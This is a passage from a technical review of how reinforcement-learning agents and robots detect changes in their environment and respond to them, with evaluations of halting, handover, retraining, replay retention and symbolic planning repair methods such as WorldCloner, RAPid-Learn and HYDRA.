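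Most of the improvement came from processing the score. In tests at medium severity, averaging the score over the last 20 steps raised the AUROC by 0.040, and correcting for the time step added 0.009. This suggests that developers should try such simple processing before building a more complicated model.

The overall ranking is weaker evidence of how well the detectors catch dynamics changes, because three of the four faults it is based on only corrupted the recorded readings. Even ACTI flagged 12.8% of normal steps at a threshold that caught 95% of anomalous ones. That is about 64 false flags in a 500-step episode, so that threshold would be unusable for an alarm on single steps.

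### Matching the signal to the change

No detector was best for every fault, but the results give developers a reasonable starting point:

| Expected change | Signal to try first | How to set the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy, missing or scrambled readings | Time-series features | Threshold from the highest scores in normal episodes |
| Noise that becomes correlated over time | DEXTER or DEEDEE | CUSUM |
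| Agent ends up in unusual states | KDE for a few features, Mahalanobis distance for many | Threshold from the highest scores in normal episodes |
| Sudden, severe dynamics change | Error in predicting the next state, as in PEDM | Threshold on single steps |
| Small or gradual dynamics change | The same error, corrected for the time step | CUSUM or an average over about 20 steps |
| Dynamics change tied to one action | The same error, recorded separately for each action | A separate CUSUM for each action |

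None of these studies tested the suggestion for changes tied to one action, which is meant to keep normal steps with other actions from diluting the evidence. An agent that already has a Dreamer world model can use the KL bound. An agent with reliable symbolic features can count broken rules, which suits a discrete change like the re-keyed door.

Developers usually can't predict which change will occur, so they may want to run two detectors with different strengths. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining DEXTER with PEDM for this reason. Running both can produce more false alarms, but if each detector raises one in at most 0.5% of normal episodes, the two together do so in at most 1%, whether or not their errors are independent. Each detector then needs a higher threshold than it would with a 1% limit of its own, and calibrating that threshold on each episode's highest score takes at least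 199 normal episodes instead of 99.

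## Stopping, handing over or retraining after an alarm

An alarm is only useful if it leads to a suitable response. Without a symbolic model, an agent can halt, switch to a safer controller, hand over to a person, or go on learning. An agent that plans ahead can also restrict its plans to familiar states as a precaution. Developers have to prepare for each of these options before deployment.

| Response | What it requires | Result at the re-keyed door |
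|---|---|---|
| Halt | A state in which standing still is safe | The agent stops toggling and does no harm |
| Switch to a safe controller | A second controller that still works after the change, and enough time to use it | The agent moves away but never gets through |
| Hand over to a person | Someone who is free, understands the problem and can act in time | The person makes the agent fetch the blue key |
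| Keep to familiar states | A measure of how familiar each planned step is | No help, because the door and the yellow key are familiar |
| Go on learning | Time, a reward signal and room for mistakes | The agent eventually tries the blue key |

### When halting is dangerous

A robot that has to balance can't simply freeze. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) studies emergency stops on the Unitree G1 humanoid robot. A running robot needs braking steps before it can stand still, and forcing it to stay upright can cause a worse fall than letting it fall in a controlled way.

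A stop policy trained in simulation brought the robot to a stable stand in 96.4% of cases when started from 179,650 poses and speeds taken from recordings of human movement. Its success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 metres per second and declined gradually at higher speeds. The limit of recovery was around 2 to 3 metres per second.

Two further networks estimate whether the robot can still stop. One predicts the probability that the stop policy will succeed, and the other predicts a danger value, which is low if the robot can come to rest before it tilts too far or drops too low. The robot attempts a stop only if both estimates have been favourable for the last five steps. Otherwise, its joints resist movement while it falls.

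In a test of 16,161 episodes, the stop policy would have failed in 797. The rule allowed 31 of these attempts and chose a controlled fall in the other 766. It also chose a controlled fall in 1,491 episodes where stopping would have worked, so about two-thirds of its 2,257 controlled falls were unnecessary. If a failed stop does damage U and a controlled fall does damage C, always trying to stop does 797U of damage, while following the rule does 31U + 2,257C. The rule is therefore worthwhile only if a failed stop does at least about three times as much damage as a controlled fall.

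On the physical robot, the stop policy failed in 28 of 30 attempts during the movement with the highest danger value. That fits the prediction but is not an independent check, because Long and colleagues did not record the robot's pose and inferred the falls from the same two estimates.

### Switching to a safe controller

A backup controller can only help while recovery is still possible. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, trained a monitor for the G1 that estimates whether a balancing controller could bring the robot back to a steady stand within three seconds. It learns the value

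V(x) = E[min g(xₖ)]

where x is the current state, xₖ runs over the states in the next three seconds, and g is zero or below when the robot is standing still. A low V means that the balancing controller will probably succeed.

Ordinary practice runs rarely reach states from which the robot can only just recover, so a monitor trained on those runs can greatly overestimate the chance of recovery from such states. Feng and colleagues therefore trained another policy to push the simulated robot towards states where the monitor's predictions were uncertain. They ran the balancing controller from those states, added the results to the training data, and repeated the process. The monitor treats any state that remains unfamiliar as unrecoverable, so the balancing controller takes over early when recovery is in doubt.

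If a robot acts 50 times a second, a novelty detector that averages its score over 20 steps takes 0.4 seconds to reflect a change fully, and the robot may already be falling by then.

A novelty can also disable the backup. Feng and colleagues varied friction, body mass and motor response in simulation, so their system should handle moderate changes in these. But if a leg motor fails completely, the balancing controller may no longer work, and the monitor's estimates would still be based on an undamaged robot.

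Other designs have a similar dependence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, describes a reinforcement-learning controller paired with a safety controller. A program calculates which states the system could soon reach and switches to the safety controller if any of them is unsafe. This can guarantee safety, but only while the calculation uses the right dynamics. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a robot that switches mid-task to a stronger policy, which would take too much computation to run all the time. This avoids retrying with the failing policy, but both policies could still fail if they learned from similar data.

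### Handing over to a person

The robot in *InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) first tries to recover from an alarm without human help. Its policy was trained to navigate from camera images by imitating people, not by reinforcement learning. After an alarm, a program finds the part of the image that raised the anomaly score. If that part is on one side, the robot turns away from it. Otherwise, the robot retraces its recent movements. If the alarm persists after a set number of attempts, the robot halts and asks for help.

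Wang and colleagues expect a person to deal with a blacked-out camera, a dead end that needs a new route, or a goal the robot can't reach. The robot handled enough of the other problems to complete a 300-metre route without intervention.

Retracing its steps helps an agent more when it meets an obstacle than when a rule it learned no longer holds. At the re-keyed door, the agent would back away into a familiar state, the alarm would stop, and its policy would send it to the same door again. Because each retreat would count as a successful recovery, the agent might never ask for help. Counting repeated alarms at the same place, and asking for help after several, would fix this.

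Handing over also fails when too many agents need help at once. A power cut on 20 December 2025 disabled many of San Francisco's traffic lights (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). Waymo's driverless taxis were designed to treat dark lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them. But they sometimes sent a confirmation request to a remote worker first, and so many requests arrived at once that replies were slow. Taxis stood at intersections, which added to the congestion. The article doesn't describe the taxis as reinforcement-learning agents, but any fleet that depends on remote staff could have this problem.

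A small team is normally enough because vehicles need help at different times. If each of 1,000 vehicles needs one minute of help every ten hours, fewer than two workers are busy on average. If a novelty makes every vehicle need that help every ten minutes instead, the fleet needs 100 workers. The fleet's operator therefore has to plan for simultaneous alarms as well as decide when an agent should ask for help, which a later section covers.

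### Keeping plans within familiar states

An agent that plans with a world model can avoid some mistakes by rejecting plans that go beyond what the model has learned. Otherwise, because a planner picks the actions with the best predicted result, it may choose actions that look good only because the model is wrong.

Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, added a penalty for unfamiliar states to DINO-WM, a world model that predicts image codes from a pretrained vision network. The planner samples many action sequences, keeps the best, samples new ones near them, and repeats. Its cost for each sequence is

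cost = distance from goal + w × Σ reconstruction error

The distance is between the last predicted state and the goal. An autoencoder trained on the same data as the world model gives the reconstruction error for each predicted state, and w sets how much familiarity counts.

The tests used a simulated robot arm that pushed small particles, pushed a rope or moved a cloth. With a weight w of 0.25, the penalty reduced the final distance from the goal by 7% for the particles, 18% for the rope and 42% for the cloth. The improvement for the rope is larger in the main results, at 27%, because those results use the best weight for each task.

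Each result is an average over only five scenes, and the cloth results vary a lot. The cloth distance was 5.4 with w at 0.25, 8.2 at 0.375 and 6.1 at 0.5. The experiments also used deliberately small training sets in unchanged environments, so they tested planning with an incomplete model, not the response to a novelty.

Checking only the predicted states can also miss absurd predictions that end in familiar states. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a world model that had never learned what happens when a simulated car enters a certain forbidden area. The model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place, and this predicted state looked familiar.

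UNISafe trains several networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, and measures how much they disagree. It treats strong disagreement as a failure, and learns a fallback policy that steers away from it as well as from known failures. In a test with the car, UNISafe classified safe and unsafe states with a balanced accuracy of 0.94, compared with 0.77 for a method that checked only the predicted state.

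UNISafe also supervised a simulated robot arm controlled by a policy trained with DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer. The arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Seo and colleagues ran the task from 1,000 starting positions.

| Safety filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
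| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Adding uncertainty to the filter lowered the failure rate by ten percentage points but raised the success rate by only four, because more attempts ran out of time. This version of the filter also overrode more than a third of the policy's actions.

Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbance occurs. Their method can stop an agent from entering situations that its training didn't cover, but not from relying on the yellow key, because disagreement between networks doesn't reveal that the door has been re-keyed.

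### Retraining with DreamerV3

Most agents have to learn before they can perform well again in a changed environment. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) presents a system that starts this learning automatically. It uses DreamerV3, which trains its policy mostly on experience generated by the world model.

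At each step, the trained world model predicts the next 15 observations and rewards. A program later compares these predictions with what happened and averages the errors. If the average error for either observations or rewards moves more than three standard deviations from its recent mean, the world model and the policy resume training. They train only on experience collected after the alarm, because older data may describe dynamics that no longer apply.

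| Agent | Change | Steps until behaviour stabilised | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-legged walker | Gear ratio of a random joint halved | Under 10,000 | About 2 minutes, simulated |
| Simulated four-legged ANYmal robot | Motors in one leg limited to a third of their speed | About 5,000 | 4 minutes, simulated |
| Real model car, one-tenth scale | Move from simulation to the real car | About 10,000 | 8 minutes |
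| The same car | Socks over the rear wheels | About 10,000 | About 8 minutes |

The walker recovered most of its reward but still tripped occasionally. Its results are averages over ten runs, and ANYmal's are averages over nine. Domberg and Schildbach also show a failed ANYmal run that never settled.

The car needed about 40,000 steps, or 33 minutes at 20 steps a second, to earn as much reward as it had in simulation. That is far fewer than the 10 million steps of its original training, but the car drove jerkily and crashed during that time. Domberg and Schildbach acknowledge that their agents have to make a mistake several times before learning to avoid it. Repeated mistakes are acceptable for a model car in a laboratory, but not for a full-sized car on a road.

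The socks made the car sometimes spin in corners, which reduced its reward by about 20%. The error for one feature, the car's turning speed, rose sharply, but the observation error averaged over all features hardly changed. A separate alarm for each important feature would catch such a change but would also raise more false alarms.

Domberg and Schildbach don't report how often false alarms occur. If the errors were normally distributed, which they may not be, a three-standard-deviation rule would raise a false alarm about once every 370 steps, or every 18 seconds on the car. Domberg and Schildbach also didn't compare their system with an agent that never stopped learning, so the experiments don't show how much the alarm contributed.

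The system stops training once the rewards, prediction errors and several internal training measures have stabilised. Domberg and Schildbach note that the right time to stop depends on the task. A damaged inspection robot in a factory might learn just enough to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic, but a rover on another planet has to keep learning.

### Which old experience to keep

Discarding all old experience after an alarm is risky, because the alarm may be false or the old conditions may return. In *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026) tested when discarding it helps.

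They explain the trade-off with a simple estimate. Suppose a program has nₒ old and n_f new measurements of a motor's strength, each with noise variance σ², and the strength has changed by M. If the old average gets weight β and the new average gets 1 − β, the expected squared error is

β²M² + β²σ²/nₒ + (1 − β)²σ²/n_f

and the best weight for the old data is

β = (σ²/n_f) ÷ (M² + σ²/nₒ + σ²/n_f)

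With 100 old measurements, 10 new ones and a variance of 1, the old data should get a weight of 0.91 if nothing has changed. The weight falls to 0.50 if the change M is 0.3 and to 0.09 if M is 1. After a small change, a large set of old data can therefore still be more useful than a small set of new data, even though the old data is slightly wrong.

In the main experiment, DreamerV3 kept learning while the dynamics of a simulated walker changed. One version trained on its full history of up to a million steps, and another only on the latest 10,000. A third, WMAR, kept a more varied selection of past experience. The table gives returns after the change, averaged over five runs.

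| Change | Full history | Latest 10,000 steps | WMAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All motors permanently at half strength | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor permanently disabled | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Motors alternate between full and half strength | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Discarding old data helped after large permanent changes, but hurt performance when the old dynamics came back or nothing had changed. In further runs, keeping only recent data raised the return by 68 when the motors dropped to 50% strength, but lowered it by 154 when they dropped only to 60%.

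Yang and colleagues also cleared the memory once, at the moment of the change, and then let it grow again. This is close to what Domberg and Schildbach's system does. After a permanent drop to half strength, the return was 425, compared with 220 for the full history in the same set of runs. When the motors alternated, it was 312, compared with 487 for the full history.

These results depend partly on the learning algorithm. With TD-MPC2, another method that learns a world model, discarding old data made almost no difference after a motor failed, but it still did harm when the old dynamics returned.

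Detecting a change isn't enough to choose the right response to it. Yang and colleagues built a program that uses the motors' responses to estimate how large a change was and whether older data is reliably more out of date. It detected the permanent drop to half strength one episode after it happened in all five runs, but recommended the better memory strategy in only three. It was right in 19 of 24 recorded histories. It also had the complete recordings, whereas a deployed agent would have to decide without knowing what came next.

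No measurement taken at the moment of the alarm can show whether a change is permanent. Somebody might change a lock back next week, for example. Developers should therefore probably archive old experience instead of deleting it, even if the agent stops training on it for a while.

### Recognising a change without knowing what to do

Zhao (2026), in *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, argues that recognising a change is easier than correcting the agent's actions. In the main experiments, Zhao made a simulated walker's torso three or five times as heavy. The walker's controller plans from camera images with a learned world model.

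The detector used a *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), a network that learns by predicting compressed codes of future observations instead of pixels. Zhao froze this network and measured how far each new code was from the normal ones. The AUROC was at least 0.99 for both the walker and a simulated running cheetah. With a threshold that flagged 5% of normal cases, the detector caught more than 95% of cases at every changed weight, including weights not used to calibrate it.

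Telling the changes apart was much harder. Zhao tried eight methods of separating weights the system already knew from new ones, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.67, close to chance.

Zhao then compared several ways of correcting the controller. Penalising unfamiliar plans didn't improve control. Training the controller further on the changed walker reduced its return on the normal walker by 20 in one set of tests and 50 in another. A single learned correction, applied everywhere, reduced that return by 410, and a coarse rule for switching corrections on and off reduced it by 40.

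Zhao's own method leaves the controller alone and trains a small network, called a local expert, for each known change. The detector's codes determine which expert to use, if any, and the expert adds a correction Δa to the controller's action. It learns from pairs of actions recorded in the changed environment, one from a more successful stretch of behaviour (a⁺) and one from a less successful stretch (a⁻). Training minimises

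max(0, m + d(ã, a⁺) − d(ã, a⁻))

where ã is the corrected action, d is the distance between two actions, and m is a margin. This moves the corrected action towards the better example and away from the worse one. It worked only when the two stretches differed clearly in return. An earlier version with less distinct pairs brought no reliable gain.

| Change to the walker | Return without correction | Effect of the local expert |
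|---|---|---|
| Torso 3 times as heavy | 26.4 | +5.3 and +6.9 |
| Torso 5 times as heavy | 26.8 | +6.0 and +8.1 |
| Gravity 5 times as strong | 21.3 | +2.6, not significant |
| Motors' gear ratio reduced to 0.3 of normal | 65.2 | −17.1, not significant |

The two figures for each heavy torso come from separate sets of 30 test episodes. Returns on the normal walker didn't change significantly. On the cheetah, the method added 11 and 5 points when the torso was five times as heavy, but had no significant effect when it was three times as heavy.

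The gains for the heavy torsos are statistically clear but tiny in practice. The same controller earned over 900 when friction or damping changed mildly. Raising a return of about 26 by 5 to 8 points closes less than 1% of that gap, and the walker still fails at its task. (Zhao describes a return of about 90 as close to normal, which doesn't fit these figures or the loss of 410 on the normal walker.)

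The AUROC of 0.99 may also overstate how easy detection is. A walker that earns 26 instead of several hundred is probably on the ground for most of the episode, so the detector may be recognising that the walker has fallen rather than that its torso is heavy. This would also explain why different weights looked alike. Zhao tested only whether the codes separated different torso weights, so the results don't show whether the codes could distinguish a heavy torso from, for example, a weak motor.

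The reduced gear ratio was harder to recognise. In a separate test, the rule that selects experts classified 46% of these cases as normal, although the return was only about 62. This rule was simpler than the detector with the AUROC of 0.99, but it determined whether the walker received a correction.

Further training may also be a better option than Zhao concludes. If the normal return is above 900, losses of 20 and 50 are only about 2% to 5% of it. After a lasting change, performance in the old environment matters only if those conditions return, and developers could keep a copy of the original controller for that case. Choosing experts at random also worked surprisingly well in the changed environments, which weakens the case for selecting them carefully.

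The study has one author, covers two simulated bodies, and uses a single training run for the main controller. The 30 test episodes show that the gains weren't due to chance differences between episodes, but another training run could produce a controller that fails differently. Training the experts also requires knowing the changes in advance and having data from them, so the experiments don't test adaptation to a true novelty.

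The study supports the claim that an excellent detection score can come with almost no recovery, because an alarm doesn't specify which joint to move. It doesn't establish that adaptation is hard in general. Domberg and Schildbach's walker, whose damage was much milder, recovered most of its reward within 10,000 steps of further training. Zhao didn't train a controller on the heavy body from the start, so a return of 34 could be poor or close to the best possible with that body.

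## Adapting the agent with a symbolic model

After detecting a novelty, a neural agent needs many new attempts to learn what to do differently. A symbolic world model can shorten this process, because one failed prediction is enough to correct the rule that produced it. WorldCloner trains its policy in simulations based on the corrected rules. Other systems plan with the rules and use reinforcement learning only to relearn the step that no longer works.

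### Practising with corrected rules

WorldCloner's policy is an ordinary neural network that learns with PPO. Once the alarm has gone off, the program repeats this loop:

1. The agent takes a real step, and the program stores it in a buffer of training data.
2. The program corrects the rules with that step.
3. It runs the policy inside the rule model and adds these imagined steps to the same buffer.
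4. From time to time, PPO updates the policy on the contents of the buffer.

The corrected rules predict that the yellow key does nothing at the re-keyed door. In the imagined steps, the agent now reaches the door, toggles it and gets no further, so PPO gradually lowers the value of standing there with the yellow key. The policy then becomes more likely to try other actions, and eventually the agent takes the blue key to the real door. When the door unlocks, the program writes a rule for it, and the imagined practice can then include the whole route to the goal.

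The policy adapts more slowly than the symbolic rule, which changes at once. In a simple one-step learning method, each update moves the value of the state s at the door a fraction α of the way towards γV(s), because toggling earns nothing and leaves the agent in s. That multiplies V(s) by 1 − α(1 − γ). If α is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the factor is 0.999, and the value takes 693 updates to halve. PPO learns from longer stretches of experience and can be faster, but it still needs many examples. Imagined steps provide some of these without more interaction with the real environment.

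For every t real steps, the program generates t ÷ η imagined ones. Balloch and colleagues used a mix of 60% real and 40% imagined steps (η = 1.5). They chose this mix by trial, because the agent no longer recovered its full performance with a larger share of imagined steps.

They mix in real experience to compensate for errors in the rules. At the re-keyed door, for example, no rule opens the door until the agent has tried the blue key, so every imagined episode that starts on the near side ends without a reward. Training on these episodes can teach the policy to avoid the yellow key, but not what to do instead. The rules may also be wrong elsewhere, because the program extends them to cells the agent has never visited, and a policy that trains mostly on imagined steps will learn those mistakes. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it separately. DreamerV2 trains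 its policy only on imagined experience and still recovered at the re-keyed door, so a large share of imagined experience isn't always harmful.

### Three tests against neural agents

Balloch and colleagues tested WorldCloner on two 8-by-8 grids in NovGrid. One had a door and two keys, and the other was a maze where the shortest route to the goal crossed lava. PPO and DreamerV2 have no detector, so they kept learning throughout. An agent counted as recovered when its average performance reached 95% of its final level. The table gives the real steps needed to recover, with what the paper calls policy updates in brackets. All figures are averages over three runs.

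| Change | WorldCloner | PPO | DreamerV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door re-keyed | 980,000 (1.63 million) | 2.25 million (2.25 million) | 530,000 (382 million) |
| Lava made safe | 83,000 (138,000) | 139,000 (139,000) | Did not adapt |
| Lava made harmful | 1.07 million (1.78 million) | 2.08 million (2.08 million) | 1.05 million (756 million) |

According to the paper's abstract, the symbolic model helps the policy adapt more efficiently than "neural-only reinforcement learning methods". This holds for PPO, which needed many more real steps in all three tests. But DreamerV2, which is also purely neural, needed little more than half as many steps as WorldCloner to recover in the door test, and about the same number when the lava became harmful. The paper's conclusion fits the results better, describing WorldCloner as comparable to neural world models, with far fewer policy updates.

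The "updates" column is misleadingly named. It seems to count all the steps the policy trained on, real and imagined, because PPO's figure equals its real steps and WorldCloner's always equals its real steps divided by 0.6. If so, DreamerV2 trained on about 720 imagined steps for each real one. WorldCloner trained on 28% fewer steps than PPO after the door change and 14% fewer when the lava became harmful. When the lava became safe, it trained on almost the same number as PPO, so the imagined steps only replaced real ones.

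Needing fewer imagined steps saves computation, which matters on a small machine. On a physical robot, reducing real steps is usually more important, because each one takes time and can cause damage. DreamerV2 needs the fewest real steps on the door task.

WorldCloner outperformed DreamerV2 most clearly when the lava became safe. Balloch and colleagues explain that DreamerV2's old route still worked, so the agent kept following it, its model kept predicting that lava was deadly, and nothing prompted its policy to change. It hadn't found the shortcut across the lava after 2.5 million steps. WorldCloner and PPO found it because their policies still varied a little, so the agents occasionally stepped into the lava, though both took more than 25,000 steps to react. PPO also found the shortcut without using rules, so rules can't explain why WorldCloner found it and DreamerV2 didn't.

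Three runs are too few to rank the agents reliably on the door test. WorldCloner and DreamerV2 both varied widely there, and in some runs they found the new solution early but couldn't converge on it. The results also depend on the set-up. In the NovGrid experiment described at the start, PPO converged again about 300,000 steps after a similar change, although on a smaller grid and at a lower reward.

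Even in the best case, the agent needed hundreds of thousands of steps to learn to pick up a different key. WorldCloner's rules were correct about the yellow key after one toggle and about the blue key after another, but updating the policy to use this knowledge was slow.

### Planning around a failed step

A planner can use a corrected rule immediately, without practice. Its rules, called *operators*, have conditions (*preconditions*) and effects, like WorldCloner's rules, but each operator describes a whole step of a task, such as unlocking the door.

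The planner builds a plan from these operators: go to the yellow key, pick it up, go to the door, unlock it, go to the goal. An *executor*, which can be a hand-written program or a learned policy, converts each operator into basic actions such as turning and moving forward. Another program translates the agent's raw observations into facts such as "door locked".

When a step doesn't have its expected effects, the rest of the plan often still works, so the agent may only have to learn a way past the broken step.

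Sarathy, Kasenberg and colleagues (2020), in *SPOTTER*, use this idea for planners that lack an operator they need. In their example a ball blocks a locked door, and no operator moves the ball away. SPOTTER then works as follows:

1. The planner finds no plan, so the agent explores with basic actions. After each action, the planner checks whether it can reach the goal from the new state.
2. By chance, the agent moves the ball. The planner now finds a plan, which is to fetch the key and open the door.
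3. The program works backwards through this plan to find the facts it depends on, such as "door not blocked". These become the effects of the new operator.
4. A separate learner uses the recorded experience to learn a policy that brings these facts about. It earns a reward of 1 when they all hold.
5. The program searches for preconditions, meaning sets of facts under which the learned value averages more than 0.9.

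The discount factor γ is 0.99, so a reward n actions away is worth 0.99ⁿ⁻¹. A value above 0.9 therefore means the policy can reach its target within about 11 actions.

Sarathy and colleagues ran SPOTTER ten times on three MiniGrid puzzles in sequence: opening a door, opening a door blocked by a ball, and going through the blocked door to a goal square. SPOTTER learned to move the ball in the second puzzle and used the new operator in the third without further learning. Over the experiment's 40,000 episodes, SPOTTER earned more reward than three versions of Q-learning, which needed 800,000 to 1 million episodes to converge.

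However, Q-learning eventually did better than SPOTTER. Sarathy and colleagues acknowledge that pure reinforcement learning will do so in any particular environment, partly because dividing a task into separate steps can rule out a more efficient solution. The learned policy also depends on exact positions, so SPOTTER's new operator would stop working if someone moved the door by a single cell.

SPOTTER assumes that the operators it already has are more or less correct. At the re-keyed door one of them is wrong, and this is the case that Goel, Shukla and colleagues (2022), in *RAPid-Learn*, address. When a step fails, their system sets up a small reinforcement-learning problem for that step alone. In each practice episode the planner brings the agent to the point of failure, and the agent explores from there with this reward:

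- +1,000 if it achieves the effects of the failed step, or of a suitable later step, and the planner can still reach the goal
- −350 if it achieves those effects but has made the goal unreachable, for example by using up materials
- −1 for every other step

The system stores the resulting policy as a new executor and runs it whenever the same operator fails.

The agent would start in front of the re-keyed door with the yellow key. Besides basic moves, RAPid-Learn lets the agent choose whole steps such as "approach the blue key", which makes the solution much easier to find. Suppose the agent had eight such choices and only one sequence of four steps worked: approach the blue key, pick it up, approach the door, unlock it. Random choice would find that sequence about once in 4,096 tries (8⁴). With five basic actions and a single working sequence of 15, it would succeed about once in 30 billion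 tries (5¹⁵). Real tasks have many working sequences, so random choice would succeed more often in both cases.

Goel and colleagues tested RAPid-Learn on a 12-by-12 crafting grid inspired by Minecraft, where the agent gathers materials to build a pogo stick. They compared it with two neural agents that had already learned the original task. *Policy reuse* continued training from the old policy, and *actor-critic transfer* continued from both the old policy and its value estimates. The table gives the average number of steps each agent needed to adapt, over ten trials. The RAPid-Learn results are for the version that favours new actions it has rarely tried.

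| Change | RAPid-Learn | Actor-critic transfer | Policy reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees break only with an axe, which the agent must find | 2,350 | 98,000 | 557,000 |
| Crafting table on fire, water must be found | 8,610 | 167,000 | 790,000 |
| Axe and fire together, with axe and water already in hand | 4,020 | 176,000 | 808,000 |
| Trees must be scraped for planks | 6,820 | 68,600 | 193,000 |
| Rubber comes only from a new kind of tree, with a tap placed in front | 28,500 | Did not converge | Did not converge |

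RAPid-Learn needed 10 to 44 times fewer steps than actor-critic transfer where both converged. Its final success rate was 95% to 98%, except in the scraping task, where it was 86% and both baselines did better.

A simpler version that explored at random was even faster in three of the five tests, although its success rate with the axe was lower. The gain therefore seems to come mostly from the planner, which reduces the problem to the one step that fails, rather than from clever exploration within that step.

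In the rubber tree example, the agent has to stand one cell away from the tree to place the tap, but the planning model has no fact that describes this position. No combination of the existing facts would have produced the solution, but the policy learned through reinforcement learning could find it using basic moves. Extracting the rubber then caused a later step of the old plan to fail, because the new kind of tree can't be broken, and RAPid-Learn had to recover from that too.

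### From grid worlds to a robot arm

RAPid-Learn's agent gets no reward until it has completed the whole broken step. With a robot arm that can move in any direction, random exploration may never complete it. *Curiosity-Driven Imagination* (Lorang, Lu and Scheutz, 2025) therefore adds rewards along the way.

As the arm explores, a program records every change in the facts and writes an operator for it. The program then generalises the operators, so that one written after the arm picks up an apple also covers picking up an orange. The planner uses these partly untested operators to plan a route to the goal, and the arm receives a reward at each checkpoint on it. If the average reward stops improving, the program raises the cost of the operators in the route by 5%, so that the planner eventually tries another route.

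Between checkpoints, the arm gets a curiosity reward

r = ‖ŝ − s‖²

where ŝ is a neural network's prediction of the next state and s is the state that follows. The reward is large where the network predicts badly, so it draws the arm towards unfamiliar situations. The same quantity served as an anomaly score in earlier sections, but here it directs exploration.

Lorang and colleagues tested agents on a simulated task, placing a can in a bin. They introduced five changes, one at a time, including a locked door in front of the bin and a light that had gone out. Each agent had ten runs and trained until it succeeded in 80% of attempts or had taken 500,000 steps. Pure reinforcement learning never succeeded after any of the changes. The new system had the best or joint-best success rate in all five tests and adapted fastest in four, ahead of several other hybrids, including RAPid-Learn.

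The exception was the locked door, where HyGOAL, a hybrid planner that Lorang and other colleagues had published in 2024, was faster. HyGOAL trains towards a growing set of goals and also learns from failed attempts by treating the state they ended in as if it had been the goal. It can aim for an event it has never experienced, such as unlocking a door, while the newer system can only plan with changes it has already come across. Overall, the newer system converged about 20% faster than HyGOAL, partly because it needs less computing. Lorang and colleagues took HyGOAL's results from the 2024 paper rather than rerunning it.

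Curiosity can also make the arm explore pointlessly. When the light was out, one of its sensors returned flat readings until the arm switched the light back on. The sudden increase in new readings then caused a lot of this exploration. The planner's checkpoints partly corrected for it, and combining checkpoint and curiosity rewards worked better than using either alone. Adapting still took tens of thousands of steps.

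### Repairing the planning model

All the hybrids described so far learn new behaviour when a step fails. If the planning model is detailed enough, a program can instead correct the model and use the planner to find new behaviour. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) presents HYDRA, a framework that does this. Its models are written in PDDL+, a planning language for environments with both discrete events, such as a collision, and continuous motion, such as a ball's flight.

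HYDRA compares what happens with what its model predicts. When they differ, it searches for a change to the model that makes the predictions match what happened. In an invented example, the model of a cart has a mass of 1 kg and a motor force of 10 newtons, so it predicts an acceleration of 10 metres per second squared. After the environment changes, the cart accelerates at only 5 metres per second squared.

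| Change to the model | Predicted acceleration | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 |
| Stronger gravity, level track | 10 | 5 |
| Mass 1.5 kg | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Mass 2 kg | 5 | 0 |
| Force 5 newtons | 5 | 0 |

Either of the last two repairs lets the planner predict this push correctly and adjust its plan at once. But the repairs describe different causes, and an operator who wants to fix the cart needs to know whether it is carrying a load or has a weak motor. One way to find out is to have someone else push the cart, since the two repaired models would then predict different results.

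This kind of search could replace "yellow" with "blue" in the preconditions for unlocking the re-keyed door. The planner would then send the agent for the blue key before the agent had ever tried it.

*Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models* (Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues, 2023) tests model repair on CartPole and reports that it deals with a class of novelties very quickly. It doesn't cover all novelties because the search can only find changes that the model can express. If the cart's wheels began to stick at one spot on the track, and the model had no term for friction that varies with position, no repair would fit.

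Mohan and colleagues built HYDRA agents for three environments: a version of CartPole with more dimensions, a pogo-stick task in Minecraft, and Science Birds, a research version of Angry Birds. Their approach therefore applies to more than one kind of task, but each environment needs its own planning model.

The Angry Birds model gives an idea of how much work this takes. *Heuristic Search For Physics-Based Problems* (2023) describes a PDDL+ model of the game that has a single action and leaves out the birds' special powers and the differences between types of pig. Even with these simplifications, the planner needed new search methods. With them, the agent passed more levels than several past champions of the game's AI competition in most of the level types tested. However, if a bird's special power changed, the model would contain nothing corresponding to it for the search to repair.

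### Is the comparison with pure reinforcement learning fair?

The hybrids start with knowledge that a person wrote down, and most of the neural agents they beat do not.

| System | What people supply | What the system works out after a change |
|---|---|---|
| WorldCloner | Named features | Corrected rules and a new policy |
| SPOTTER | Operators, an executor for each, translation into facts | A missing operator and a policy for it |
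| RAPid-Learn | Operators, executors, translation into facts, names of new objects and actions | A policy for the failed step |
| Curiosity-Driven Imagination | Operators for the original task, translation into facts | New operators and a policy |
| HYDRA | A planning model of the whole environment | Corrections to that model |

WorldCloner depends least on hand-written knowledge because it learns its rules. Its policy uses PPO, so comparing it with PPO nearly isolates the effect of the rules. It needed roughly half as many real environment steps as PPO, a much smaller advantage than RAPid-Learn's.

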